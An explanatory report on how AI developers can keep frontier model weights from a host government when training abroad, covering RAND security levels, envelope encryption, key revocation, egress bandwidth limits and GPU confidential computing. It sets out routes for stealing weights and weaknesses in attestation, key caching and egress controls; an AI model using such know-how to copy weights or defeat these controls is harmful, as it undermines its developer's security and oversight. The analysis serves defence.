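# Keeping frontier model weights from a host government when training abroad

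## What can a host government reach when a frontier model is trained on its territory?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time, and companies train them in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. American developers have mostly built those data centers at home, but some of the next ones may be abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) attributes this to slow grid connections and local opposition in parts of the United States, and to plentiful energy, quick permits and state money in places such as the Gulf. A company that trains a model in another country puts a working copy of it on machines that the government of that country, the host state, can physically reach.

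A developer can try to keep the host from taking that copy in a few ways. It can encrypt the model whenever it is stored on a disk. It can use confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program inside a protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. It can also do the last stages of training in its home country, so that the finished model never goes abroad. How much these measures help depends on what there is to take and on what a government can do that a remote hacker can't.

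### What sits on the machines

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. To produce text, a fairly short program turns the input into numbers, multiplies them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all the money and effort of training goes into producing the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organization whose report on weight security underlies much of the later work, lists only two other things a thief needs to run the model. These are computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. The report's cost figures are old, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half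 a cent per thousand tokens.

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over and over. At each step the cluster runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and works back through the layers to find the gradient: for every weight, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. A procedure called the optimizer then makes the change. The common choice is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight *w*, one of its gradient *g* and one of the gradient's square:

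*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here η sets the step size, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects the averages during the first steps. *m* and *v* are the optimizer state. They aren't needed to run the model, but a training run cannot resume exactly where it stopped without them.

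Training runs on chips called accelerators, and no single accelerator can hold all of these numbers. Each has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor, up to 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Developers therefore split the model across a group of accelerators and run many such groups in parallel on different text. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients over the cluster's internal network so that they all start the next step with the same weights. In some setups, each accelerator keeps only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest from other accelerators, layer by layer, as needed.

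Parts fail often in a cluster of this size, so the training run saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the weights and usually the optimizer state. During a run, the weights are in the accelerators' memory, on the cables between them and on the storage system, usually in many copies. Encryption can protect the weights on the disks and cables, but the accelerators compute on unencrypted weights.

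### How large the prize is, and how long it takes to copy

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per weight. One trillion is a round number, because developers do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but it agrees with RAND's assumption that the weights of such models run to terabytes. For each weight, a common Adam setup keeps those 2 bytes, a more precise 4-byte copy, and 4 bytes for each of the two averages. The full training state is therefore 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB. Gradients take up more memory during a training step, but a checkpoint does not need them.

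| | Size | Copy at 1 gigabit per second | Copy at 100 gigabits per second | Copies on one 122 TB drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 160 seconds | 61 |
| Full training state | 14 TB | 31 hours | 19 minutes | 8 |

The times assume that nothing else is using the link and that the receiving disks keep up. The drive in the last column is an ordinary commercial product. Since 2025, Solidigm, a maker of data center storage, has sold a 122 TB solid-state drive that fits in a coat pocket. A thief who only wants to use the model needs only the data in the first row. Even someone who wants to train it further can start from the weights alone and build up new averages, with some loss of efficiency.

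RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice or block than transferring a few files. Its recommended measures against capable states include hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data. Those limits have to be strict, because a thief could send out 2 TB in ninety days at about 2 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one video call. They also constrain only a thief who has to use the monitored link, not someone who can walk into the building and leave with a drive.

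### How a host differs from a remote thief

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting flaws in outdated software to military takeover. An intelligence service working from another continent will usually find digital methods easy, but planting devices, breaking in and recruiting staff difficult and risky. A host government will tend to find those physical and human methods easier and less risky than the digital ones.

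The host government has physical possession of the servers or can take it at any time. Its customs officers can open the crates before the servers reach the site. A local company may own the building and employ the technicians who swap failed parts. If a technician sends a server to a government laboratory instead of the recycler, the developer may see only a repair record.

Brookings points out that governments may also hold lawful-access powers that compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always match US interests. Unlike a hacker, a government might be able to order a data center's operator to copy the weights, and might also forbid the operator to tell its customer.

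A host government also has less direct access through staff and utilities. The human methods on RAND's list include bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs, all of which are easier for a government that issues engineers' residence permits. Its regulators also oversee power, cooling water and fiber routes. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, told a conference in November 2026 that data centers must be "secured as sovereign assets", with protection that extends to substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access. This is sound practice against Iran or a criminal gang, but it also gives the host's own security officials an ongoing reason to know how the site's defenses work.

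A host government also has more time than a remote intruder, who has to finish before someone notices. It can try a method on one server, wait, and try again when more servers of the same type arrive, for as long as the site operates. It can also keep an encrypted copy of the weights for years in case the key leaks.

Most of the RAND report's discussion of states assumes a foreign nation that copies the weights in secret, so the analysis was not designed for a host government. The report warns that organizations based in countries whose intelligence services have used state power on their own soil "will have a significantly harder time" than the discussion implies. The warning concerns where a company is based, but the same reasoning applies to a single overseas site.

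### Covert copying and open seizure

While relations are good, a host profits from the partnership and wants to keep it. For instance, the UAE's access to advanced US chips without individual licences runs only until about April 2027, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and the discovery of a theft would make an extension less likely. A host in this position will copy the weights secretly or not at all, so it has to avoid stopping machines, breaking seals or leaving unexplained traffic. The developer's best defenses are therefore those that make copying easier to notice: remote checks on which chips and software are running, cameras, an exact count of drives, limits on outgoing data, and its own people on site. None of them gives certainty after the fact because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can take weights without altering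 the original, so the owner never learns of the loss.

A host government would seize the site openly in a crisis, such as a war, a break with Washington or a change of regime. Police or soldiers would take the building, and the host would no longer mind that the developer knew. Alarms would not deter it at that point, so they would help only if they triggered a response within seconds or minutes, such as withdrawing decryption keys or forcing a shutdown. HBM loses its contents when the power goes, so the host would have to keep the machines running to recover weights from it. It may get little from encrypted disks whose keys are in another country. The host would also get the accelerators, which it could use to run whatever it had copied. Seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold 2 TB of weights.

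A protection that works against covert theft can be nearly worthless against open seizure, and the reverse is also true. Frequent remote checks may expose a slow covert operation but would not stop a battalion. An automatic key wipe could keep the keys from the battalion, but it would never trigger if a technician copied one server a month. A host might also combine the two approaches, spending a year quietly learning where the keys are and who controls them before acting openly. Soldiers at the site would not necessarily be a warning, because they might be there to defend it. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Emirati planners have since been working air defenses into the design of the country's largest AI project.

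### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's report, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which can probably stop the corresponding class. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, the kind that top states can mount more than a hundred times a year.

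The strongest class, OC5, covers top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. RAND compares the effort to that of up to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, in fields that include human intelligence as well as hacking. SL5 is the security level that could plausibly withstand such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* provides a first draft of its detailed requirements.

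A host government is hard to place on this scale. RAND combines money, skill, staff and existing access into a single ranking, which works well enough when they rise together, but a host may have mediocre hackers and complete access to the building. The UAE's rank as a cyber power is therefore a poor guide to what it could do to a server in Abu Dhabi. The evidence is also weakest on the questions that matter most here. The report relies largely on interviews with 32 experts, who broadly agreed about ordinary digital attacks but gave widely varying answers about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones.

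Developers do not announce their security level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well below that. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force of about forty people that wants to make SL5 possible within three years, which gives her relevant expertise but also a position to advocate. Her estimate is more than a year old, and companies may have moved since. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most developers were at SL2 to SL3, and SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national program to reach SL5. If these estimates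 are still roughly right, developers would be placing models abroad with defenses two levels below SL5, the level meant to withstand a determined top-tier state. Even SL5 was designed with a foreign attacker in mind.

### Stargate UAE

The main current case is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers, originally on a single site of 26 square kilometers. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose cost The Straits Times puts at $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). These American companies would therefore run the machines in a complex built by a firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security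 adviser and the president's brother.

The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Officials cited in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave 500 megawatts for the campus's first phase, which conflicts with the other accounts. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 megawatts would follow "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). At the end of October The National still described that capacity as expected and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. The Straits Times reported that, after the Iranian attacks, the later phases will probably be scattered across the country, though G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

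OpenAI has also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI, and regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in its next financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An investor has no right to the weights, but it does have a kind of influence that a foreign hacker lacks.

In coverage up to mid-November 2026, no developer, including OpenAI, had publicly committed to training frontier models at the site. Its backers mostly describe inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has spoken of connecting every UAE government agency and commercial institution to advanced models, and the ambassador has spoken of serving perhaps half the world's population.

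The Brookings paper treats where to run inference and where to train as separate decisions. Inference works better near its users because distance adds delay. Training depends far less on location, so a company that trains in the Gulf does so for power, capital or speed of construction, and could in principle train elsewhere. The paper identifies particular risk at sites that develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as part of development. It is a scoping paper for a longer project and does not estimate the probability of these risks.

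The division protects the weights themselves less than it may seem to. A server that answers requests has to hold the finished model in memory, so inference abroad already exposes the 2 TB in the example above. Training abroad also exposes the optimizer state, a series of unreleased checkpoints, and some of the data, code and methods behind them. That know-how is hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that it is spread across source code, documents and people, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation. The company can keep a model's final checkpoint at home only if it does not also serve that model from the host's territory.

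## What does encrypting the stored weights protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Encrypting stored data, known as encryption at rest, is routine in commercial data centers and slows a training run only slightly. It makes a checkpoint unreadable to anyone who has the disk but not the key. How well it protects the weights from a host government therefore depends mostly on where the keys are kept and how often a usable copy of one reaches machines in the host's territory.

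### Two layers of keys

A cipher such as AES-256 uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key to turn a file into ciphertext that looks like random data, and the same key turns it back. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵⁰ years on average to guess the key.

A developer could encrypt every checkpoint with a single key, but that key would have to be on the cluster whenever the cluster saved or loaded anything, and it would open everything at once. The usual design, envelope encryption, has two layers. For checkpoint number *i*:

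*Cᵢ* = Encrypt(*Dᵢ*, checkpoint *i*)

*Wᵢ* = Encrypt(*M*, *Dᵢ*)

*Dᵢ* is a data key that the system generates for that one checkpoint. *M* is the master key, which encrypts only data keys. The cluster stores the encrypted checkpoint *Cᵢ* next to the encrypted, or "wrapped", data key *Wᵢ*, and erases its unencrypted copy of *Dᵢ*. Someone who copies both *Cᵢ* and *Wᵢ* cannot decrypt the checkpoint without *M*.

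The master key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs encryption internally and does not output its keys. If the module is in Virginia and the cluster is in Abu Dhabi, a server sends the module a wrapped data key of a few dozen bytes and gets the unwrapped key back in a fraction of a second, far less time than the cluster needs to read a 14 TB checkpoint from storage. Keeping the master key in the United States therefore adds almost no delay, though restarts then depend on the connection.

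### Saving and reloading a checkpoint

To save a checkpoint, the accelerators copy their slices of the weights and optimizer state into the ordinary memory of the servers that house them. The servers encrypt the slices with a new data key, write the ciphertext to storage, have the security module wrap the data key, and discard the unwrapped copy. In a variant of this design, the servers wrap the data key themselves with a public key whose private half never leaves the module. They can then save checkpoints without contacting the United States, but to read one back they need the module there to unwrap its data key.

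Reloading is the riskier step. After a failure, the servers send the wrapped key to the module, which checks that the request comes from an authorized account. If it does, the module returns the data key over an encrypted connection, and the servers decrypt the checkpoint and load the plain weights into the accelerators. If a run restarts five times a day, a usable key enters the host's territory five times a day. An ordinary login also does not show who controls the server making the request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a stricter policy that releases keys only to a machine that has passed remote attestation, a hardware-signed check of the software it is running.

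Some sites encrypt whole storage volumes instead of individual checkpoints. The volume's key then stays in server memory while the volume is in use, and a host that captures the key can decrypt every old checkpoint stored there. Using a separate data key for each checkpoint limits what the host gains from capturing any one key.

### Drives without power, and machines still running

If a technician passes a stolen drive to the host's intelligence service, or soldiers carry off the storage racks after the power has failed, the host gets ciphertext and wrapped keys. It can't use either if the master key is outside the country and no data key is cached on site. In these cases, encryption at rest protects equally well against secret theft and open seizure. It also protects drives that the developer's staff abandon in an evacuation.

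The host can keep those drives for years, so how the data keys are sent matters more than usual. The keys cross fiber that the host's telecom companies may operate, and the host can record that traffic. A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, probably wouldn't break AES-256, but it would break older public-key methods for setting up an encrypted connection. If the connection used one of those methods, the host could then recover the data keys from the recorded traffic. Standards bodies have already published newer key-exchange methods that are meant to resist this.

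The weights are exposed while the cluster is running, because the accelerators compute on unencrypted weights and the servers hold a data key during every save and reload. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for models of this size, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Someone with administrator control of the servers could get the weights without breaking any encryption, either by reading them out of memory or by changing the save routine to write a second, unencrypted copy to another disk.

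Security specialists also seem to see the protection of weights in use as the larger gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ten areas for investment by importance. Protecting weights and other sensitive components while they are in use ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Encryption of stored data is not on the list. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but that company has no obvious reason to play down storage encryption.

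### Revoking and destroying keys

Keeping the master key at home gives the developer two ways to cut off a site. It can revoke the site's access, so that the security module stops unwrapping data keys for that site. This takes effect quickly and is reversible. The developer can also destroy the master key and all its backups, after which nobody, including the developer, can decrypt the checkpoints. Cloud key services commonly wait days or weeks before destroying a key, to guard against mistakes, so in an emergency the developer would revoke access first.

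| What the host has when the developer acts | After revocation | After destruction of the master key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped key | Unreadable while access stays off | Unreadable permanently |
| Encrypted checkpoint and its plain data key | Readable | Readable |
| A running job | Weights still in memory; the job runs until it next needs a key | The same |
| An unencrypted copy of the weights | Readable | Readable |

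Neither action affects a copy that the host has already decrypted. A crisis plan could easily overlook the third row. A job that has loaded its checkpoint no longer needs the key, so revoking the key alone doesn't stop it, and soldiers who keep the power on control machines that hold the unencrypted weights. The developer also has to shut the machines down, using software or power controls that the host may have disconnected by then.

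Destroying the master key is the only reliable way to make a copied checkpoint unreadable. Deleting the checkpoint's wrapped key may not work, because the host may have copied that too. It therefore makes sense to give each overseas site its own master key and replace it regularly. The developer can then destroy the keys to old checkpoints, or to a whole site, without losing the copies it keeps at home under a different key.

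### Caches, stray copies and people

If every restart depends on a connection to Virginia, a broken cable can stop a cluster that costs billions of dollars. Operators therefore have a strong reason to cache data keys on site temporarily or install a second security module there, but both weaken the protection. If servers cache keys for 24 hours, the host has up to 24 hours after a revocation to use them. A local module may resist attempts to extract the master key, but it will unwrap data keys for anyone who controls an authorized server or account. The host could also cut the cable itself to stop the developer's revocation from reaching a local module. If the only module were in Virginia, cutting the cable would deprive the host of keys.

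Copies outside the main storage system are another weak point. Researchers copy checkpoints to test them or convert them to a smaller format, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose a model however well the running system protects it. Logs can also expose the weights. When a program crashes, the operating system may write its memory to a local disk to help engineers find the fault, and that file can include data keys or pieces of the weights. To limit stray copies, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists cloud policies that block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

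Several other controls in that report are weaker when the attacker is the host government. Anthropic accepts logins to systems that contain weights only from devices it has approved, and it rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations. This hinders a thief in another country who has a stolen password, but a host government is already inside the approved location and can reach the approved devices. Requiring a second employee to approve access to weights works better, provided that this employee is outside the country, because the government could compel both employees if they were inside it. The administrators of the key service need to be outside the country for the same reason. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider's administrative interface can duplicate a service or rewrite its security policy even where operators cannot read the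 data directly. Keeping the master key in Virginia therefore adds little protection if an engineer in Abu Dhabi can change the rules for its release.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Whether the post is right about Anthropic is a separate question, and the company's deputy chief information security officer left a note in response. The general claim is hard to dispute for a developer that rents its machines, though separate encryption can limit what a provider's failure exposes.

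### Limits on outbound traffic

Unencrypted weights are hard to move because they run to terabytes, but encryption at rest also undoes part of that advantage. A host that already has the encrypted drives needs only a 32-byte key, which fits in a text message. Limits on outbound data cannot stop someone from sending the key. They are meant to stop someone from reading unencrypted weights on a running machine and sending them out over the network.

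Of the sources on weight security discussed here, Anthropic gives the fullest public account of such limits. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published in May 2025, reports "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. These controls restrict how fast data can leave the environments where weights are stored, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the system.

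At a limit of 100 GB a day, sending out 2 TB takes 20 days. The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the site legitimately has to send. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that all the text a top model produces over its lifetime would probably exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude, so a thief would need a substantial share of the outgoing capacity. A later post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model is roughly 1 TB, so a limit that just matched customer demand would allow the weights to be sent out in about one day. A commenter on that post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day, and weights of 1 to 10 TB. These are outsiders' rough guesses, but they show why compressing the text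 would help, since less legitimate traffic permits a lower limit.

A site that only trains sends no responses to customers, so its limit on outbound data could be much lower than at a site that serves a model. That favors training abroad over running inference there, at least against a remote thief.

Network limits protect much less against the host, whose people can carry the weights out of the building on a drive and may not even need to take it out of the country. The equipment that enforces the limits is also on the host's territory, where someone could run a second cable around it. The limits do complement storage encryption, because drives removed from the storage system contain only ciphertext and plain weights cannot leave quickly by wire. But a local employee with government backing could still get access to a running machine and copy the plain weights onto a drive brought in for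 the purpose.

Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop such an attacker. The 2025 account describes them as mainly a defense against sophisticated non-state groups. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary on ai.rud.is, reports that the company still lists outbound limits among its ten notable controls. According to the summary, Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel exploits outside the scope of its protections, and says no frontier developer meets that standard. It also expects the problem to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

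### The risk of losing the data

Keeping as few copies of the weights as possible and holding every key at home helps guard against theft, but the war in the Gulf has shown that data stored in only one place can be lost. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers, so that a failure in one need not stop the others. After the Iranian strikes of March 2026, AWS spent six months trying to recover its damaged zones. On September 15 it gave up on one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS wrote on its dashboard that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" that zone. It was still working on the other two, which the attacks had also affected. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients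 to quit Middle East data centers* reproduces the dashboard statement.

The loss in Bahrain was worse. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS began advising customers to move after the first zone there was hit in March, and that most did so before disruption to a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable. MongoDB, a database company that ran services on AWS, told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that workloads in Bahrain could not be migrated and that data stored only in that region could not be recovered. AWS said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services, which spread copies across several buildings in one country, were designed to withstand.

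A training run with all its checkpoints in the UAE would face the same risk, and could lose months of work. The master key also needs a backup, because losing the only copy in Virginia would make the checkpoints permanently unreadable. The developer can keep a backup key in a second security module elsewhere in the United States without exposing anything to the host.

Copies of the checkpoints are harder to reconcile with the other defenses, because sending them home uses the outgoing link that the developer wants to restrict. Sending one full 14 TB training state per week takes an average of about 185 megabits per second. A thief who took over that bandwidth could send out the 2 TB of weights in a day. Sending only the weights each week takes about 26 megabits per second but makes a restart less exact. The developer could also fly encrypted drives home, and a customs officer who copied one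 on the way out would get only ciphertext.

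## How does confidential computing work on AI accelerators, and can it cover a training run?

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while a cluster is using them, which encryption at rest can't do. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor isolates even from the operating system and its administrator. The developer can use remote attestation to check the software inside the TEE before releasing the decryption key.

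Ordinary processors had TEEs for years before accelerators did. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, call Nvidia's H100 the first commercially available GPU with one. (GPUs, originally graphics chips, are the most common kind of AI accelerator.)

### One session, step by step

A typical AI server has two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs. In a cloud data center, a program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and can normally read the memory of each one. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can therefore copy whatever the customer loads.

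A confidential session begins by removing that access. The CPU starts a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, but it can read only ciphertext from the memory. While the virtual machine loads, the CPU also computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.

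The GPU then starts in confidential mode. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the chip sets aside a protected region of its HBM, and hardware firewalls stop the CPU and neighboring GPUs from reaching it, according to an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode also disables detailed profiling and precise timers, because both could leak information about protected memory. According to Nvidia's H100 white paper, the GPU's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and attestation follows.

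For attestation, a small program in the virtual machine collects one signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU. The signing keys trace back to certificates from the manufacturers, and the reports contain hashes of the software and firmware in use. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the program then sends the reports to a key broker, a server that the developer can run in its own country. The broker forwards them to an attestation service, which verifies the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. That service may pass part of the work to verification services run by Nvidia or Intel.

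If everything matches, the broker releases the data key, encrypted because the host may control the network between the broker and the TEE. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The broker encrypts the data key with that public key, and only the TEE that holds the private key can decrypt it. If the host took a genuine report from one machine and presented it from another, it would get a reply that it couldn't read.

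The virtual machine can now read the encrypted checkpoint from storage and decrypt it in protected memory. On current systems, the GPU can't fetch data from that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again with the session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU reads the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU, and decrypts it inside the protected region of HBM. It then computes on the unencrypted weights at almost normal speed.

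### Who the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the people who administer it, but it still has to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD. A flaw in their chips could expose the weights, and someone who stole one of their signing keys could forge an attestation report. All three companies are American, which suits an American developer worried about a foreign host. But the chips pass through factories, warehouses and customs before they reach the site, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list tampering on the way as a risk.

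The developer's own software matters just as much, because a valid report shows that an approved program is running, but that program may still have bugs. Suppose the developer finds a serious flaw in version 12 and moves to version 13, but forgets to remove version 12 from the approved list. The host can then start version 12, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Attackers could also insert malicious code during the build, before anyone has computed the program's hash. To catch this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which separate parties compile the same source code and check that the results are identical.

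Nvidia's architecture also leaves customers to encrypt network connections between applications and protect stored data separately. The site operator can still refuse to run a job or stop it at any time. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the system in terms of a model owner, a data owner and an infrastructure provider who don't trust one another. Its examples are mostly hospitals and banks that want to run someone else's model on their own data. A government that owns the building is a much more capable opponent than the infrastructure provider in those examples.

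Pattern Labs and Anthropic take their threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Its stated aim is to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is viable depends on the attacker's budget and the value of the data, and a government trying to obtain a frontier model has a large budget and a valuable target. The protection also depends on nobody being able to extract secrets from the chip packages by physical means, which is harder to assume when the host has the machines.

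### Where the key service should be

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes design principles for inference rather than a finished system. The design is meant to prevent any program except the inference program from reading the weights, including the server's operating system. The model owner should be able to confirm that the inference program is the one it authorized, and to trace the weights through the code to make sure nothing copies them out.

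These goals depend on the service that releases the keys, and the paper considers three places to run it. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, but whoever controls the provider or the developer's administrator account can then rewrite the release policy. The developer could instead run a key service on its own machine, but building that service securely, protecting a connection over an outside network and checking attestation reports correctly are all difficult. The last option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it.

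According to the paper, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for this last option. At a site abroad, that would put the master key in a TEE on the host's territory instead of keeping it at home. RAND's reasoning makes sense when the main danger is a thief or a disloyal employee who reaches the key service, but when it is the host government, running the key service on the developer's own machine in the United States seems better. The developer could run it inside another TEE there, which would provide much of what RAND wants without sending the master key abroad.

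The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline for the riskiest models and connecting it only when an inference server needs to load the weights. This is practical for a server that loads a model once and runs for weeks. A training run that restarts several times a day would need the key service online almost continuously.

### Protection on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia has extended confidential computing from a single GPU to a whole rack over three generations of hardware. On Hopper, it initially covered only one GPU at a time. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one protected virtual machine. To improve performance, this mode does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Software on the server can't read that traffic, but someone who taps the wiring might be able to.

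Blackwell also encrypts NVLink. Nvidia says its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with NVLink encrypted. The next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a full rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 system as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them, and Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale TEE. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection within that domain. Nvidia lists the system as in full production.

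| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted in the 8-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack |
| Between servers or racks | Outside the protected group | Outside the protected group | Outside the protected group |
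| Contents of HBM | Firewalls and chip package | Apparently the same | Protected, but Nvidia does not specify how |

Sources for the last row describe HBM protection inconsistently. Asad and Grunseid write that the system keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what it encrypts covers PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and NVLink traffic, not HBM. ACM Queue describes firewalls around a region in which the GPU works at full speed. Lee and colleagues treat GPU memory as safe because it sits inside the chip package, where it is hard to tamper with. On Hopper and Blackwell, the weights in HBM are therefore probably unencrypted, and the firewalls and the package protect them.

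CPUs encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine because their memory modules are separate parts that someone could probe. Encrypting a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would mean processing far more data per second. VentureBeat puts HBM bandwidth at about 8 terabytes per second for a Blackwell GPU and 22 for a Rubin GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured encryption speeds of at most 13.9 gigabytes per second on one CPU core. Dedicated circuits are much faster than a CPU core, but Nvidia would have to fit enough of them into every GPU.

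### Accelerators from other companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential virtual machines. These protect computation on the CPU, but not necessarily on an attached accelerator. AMD's SEV-SNP provides the CPU protection in many of Nvidia's systems, but that doesn't mean AMD's own accelerators are protected.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two designs. In the first, an accelerator with native support for confidential computing, such as the H100, can decrypt data, isolate its memory and produce its own attestation report. In the second, an accelerator without native support is attached to the CPU's protected virtual machine, and hardware rules stop other software from reaching the accelerator. They warn that this second approach is "not airtight", and data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. A developer that wants to train abroad on Google's TPUs, Amazon's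 Trainium chips or AMD's accelerators has to find out which design the supplier uses.

Amazon also designed its Nitro servers to give its own staff no access to customer data, put that promise in its service terms and had an outside company review the design. The promise may reassure a customer worried about Amazon's employees, but it does not bind a foreign government.

### What confidential inference costs

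Inference suits confidential computing because the weights are loaded onto the GPUs only once. A server with eight 288 GB Blackwell Ultra GPUs has 2.3 TB of HBM, enough for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Loading 250 GB of weights onto each GPU would take 25 seconds at the roughly 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted link. In a separate test they measured only 3.5 GB per second, at which loading would take 71 seconds, compared with 5 seconds without encryption. Either delay is negligible for a server that then answers requests for days.

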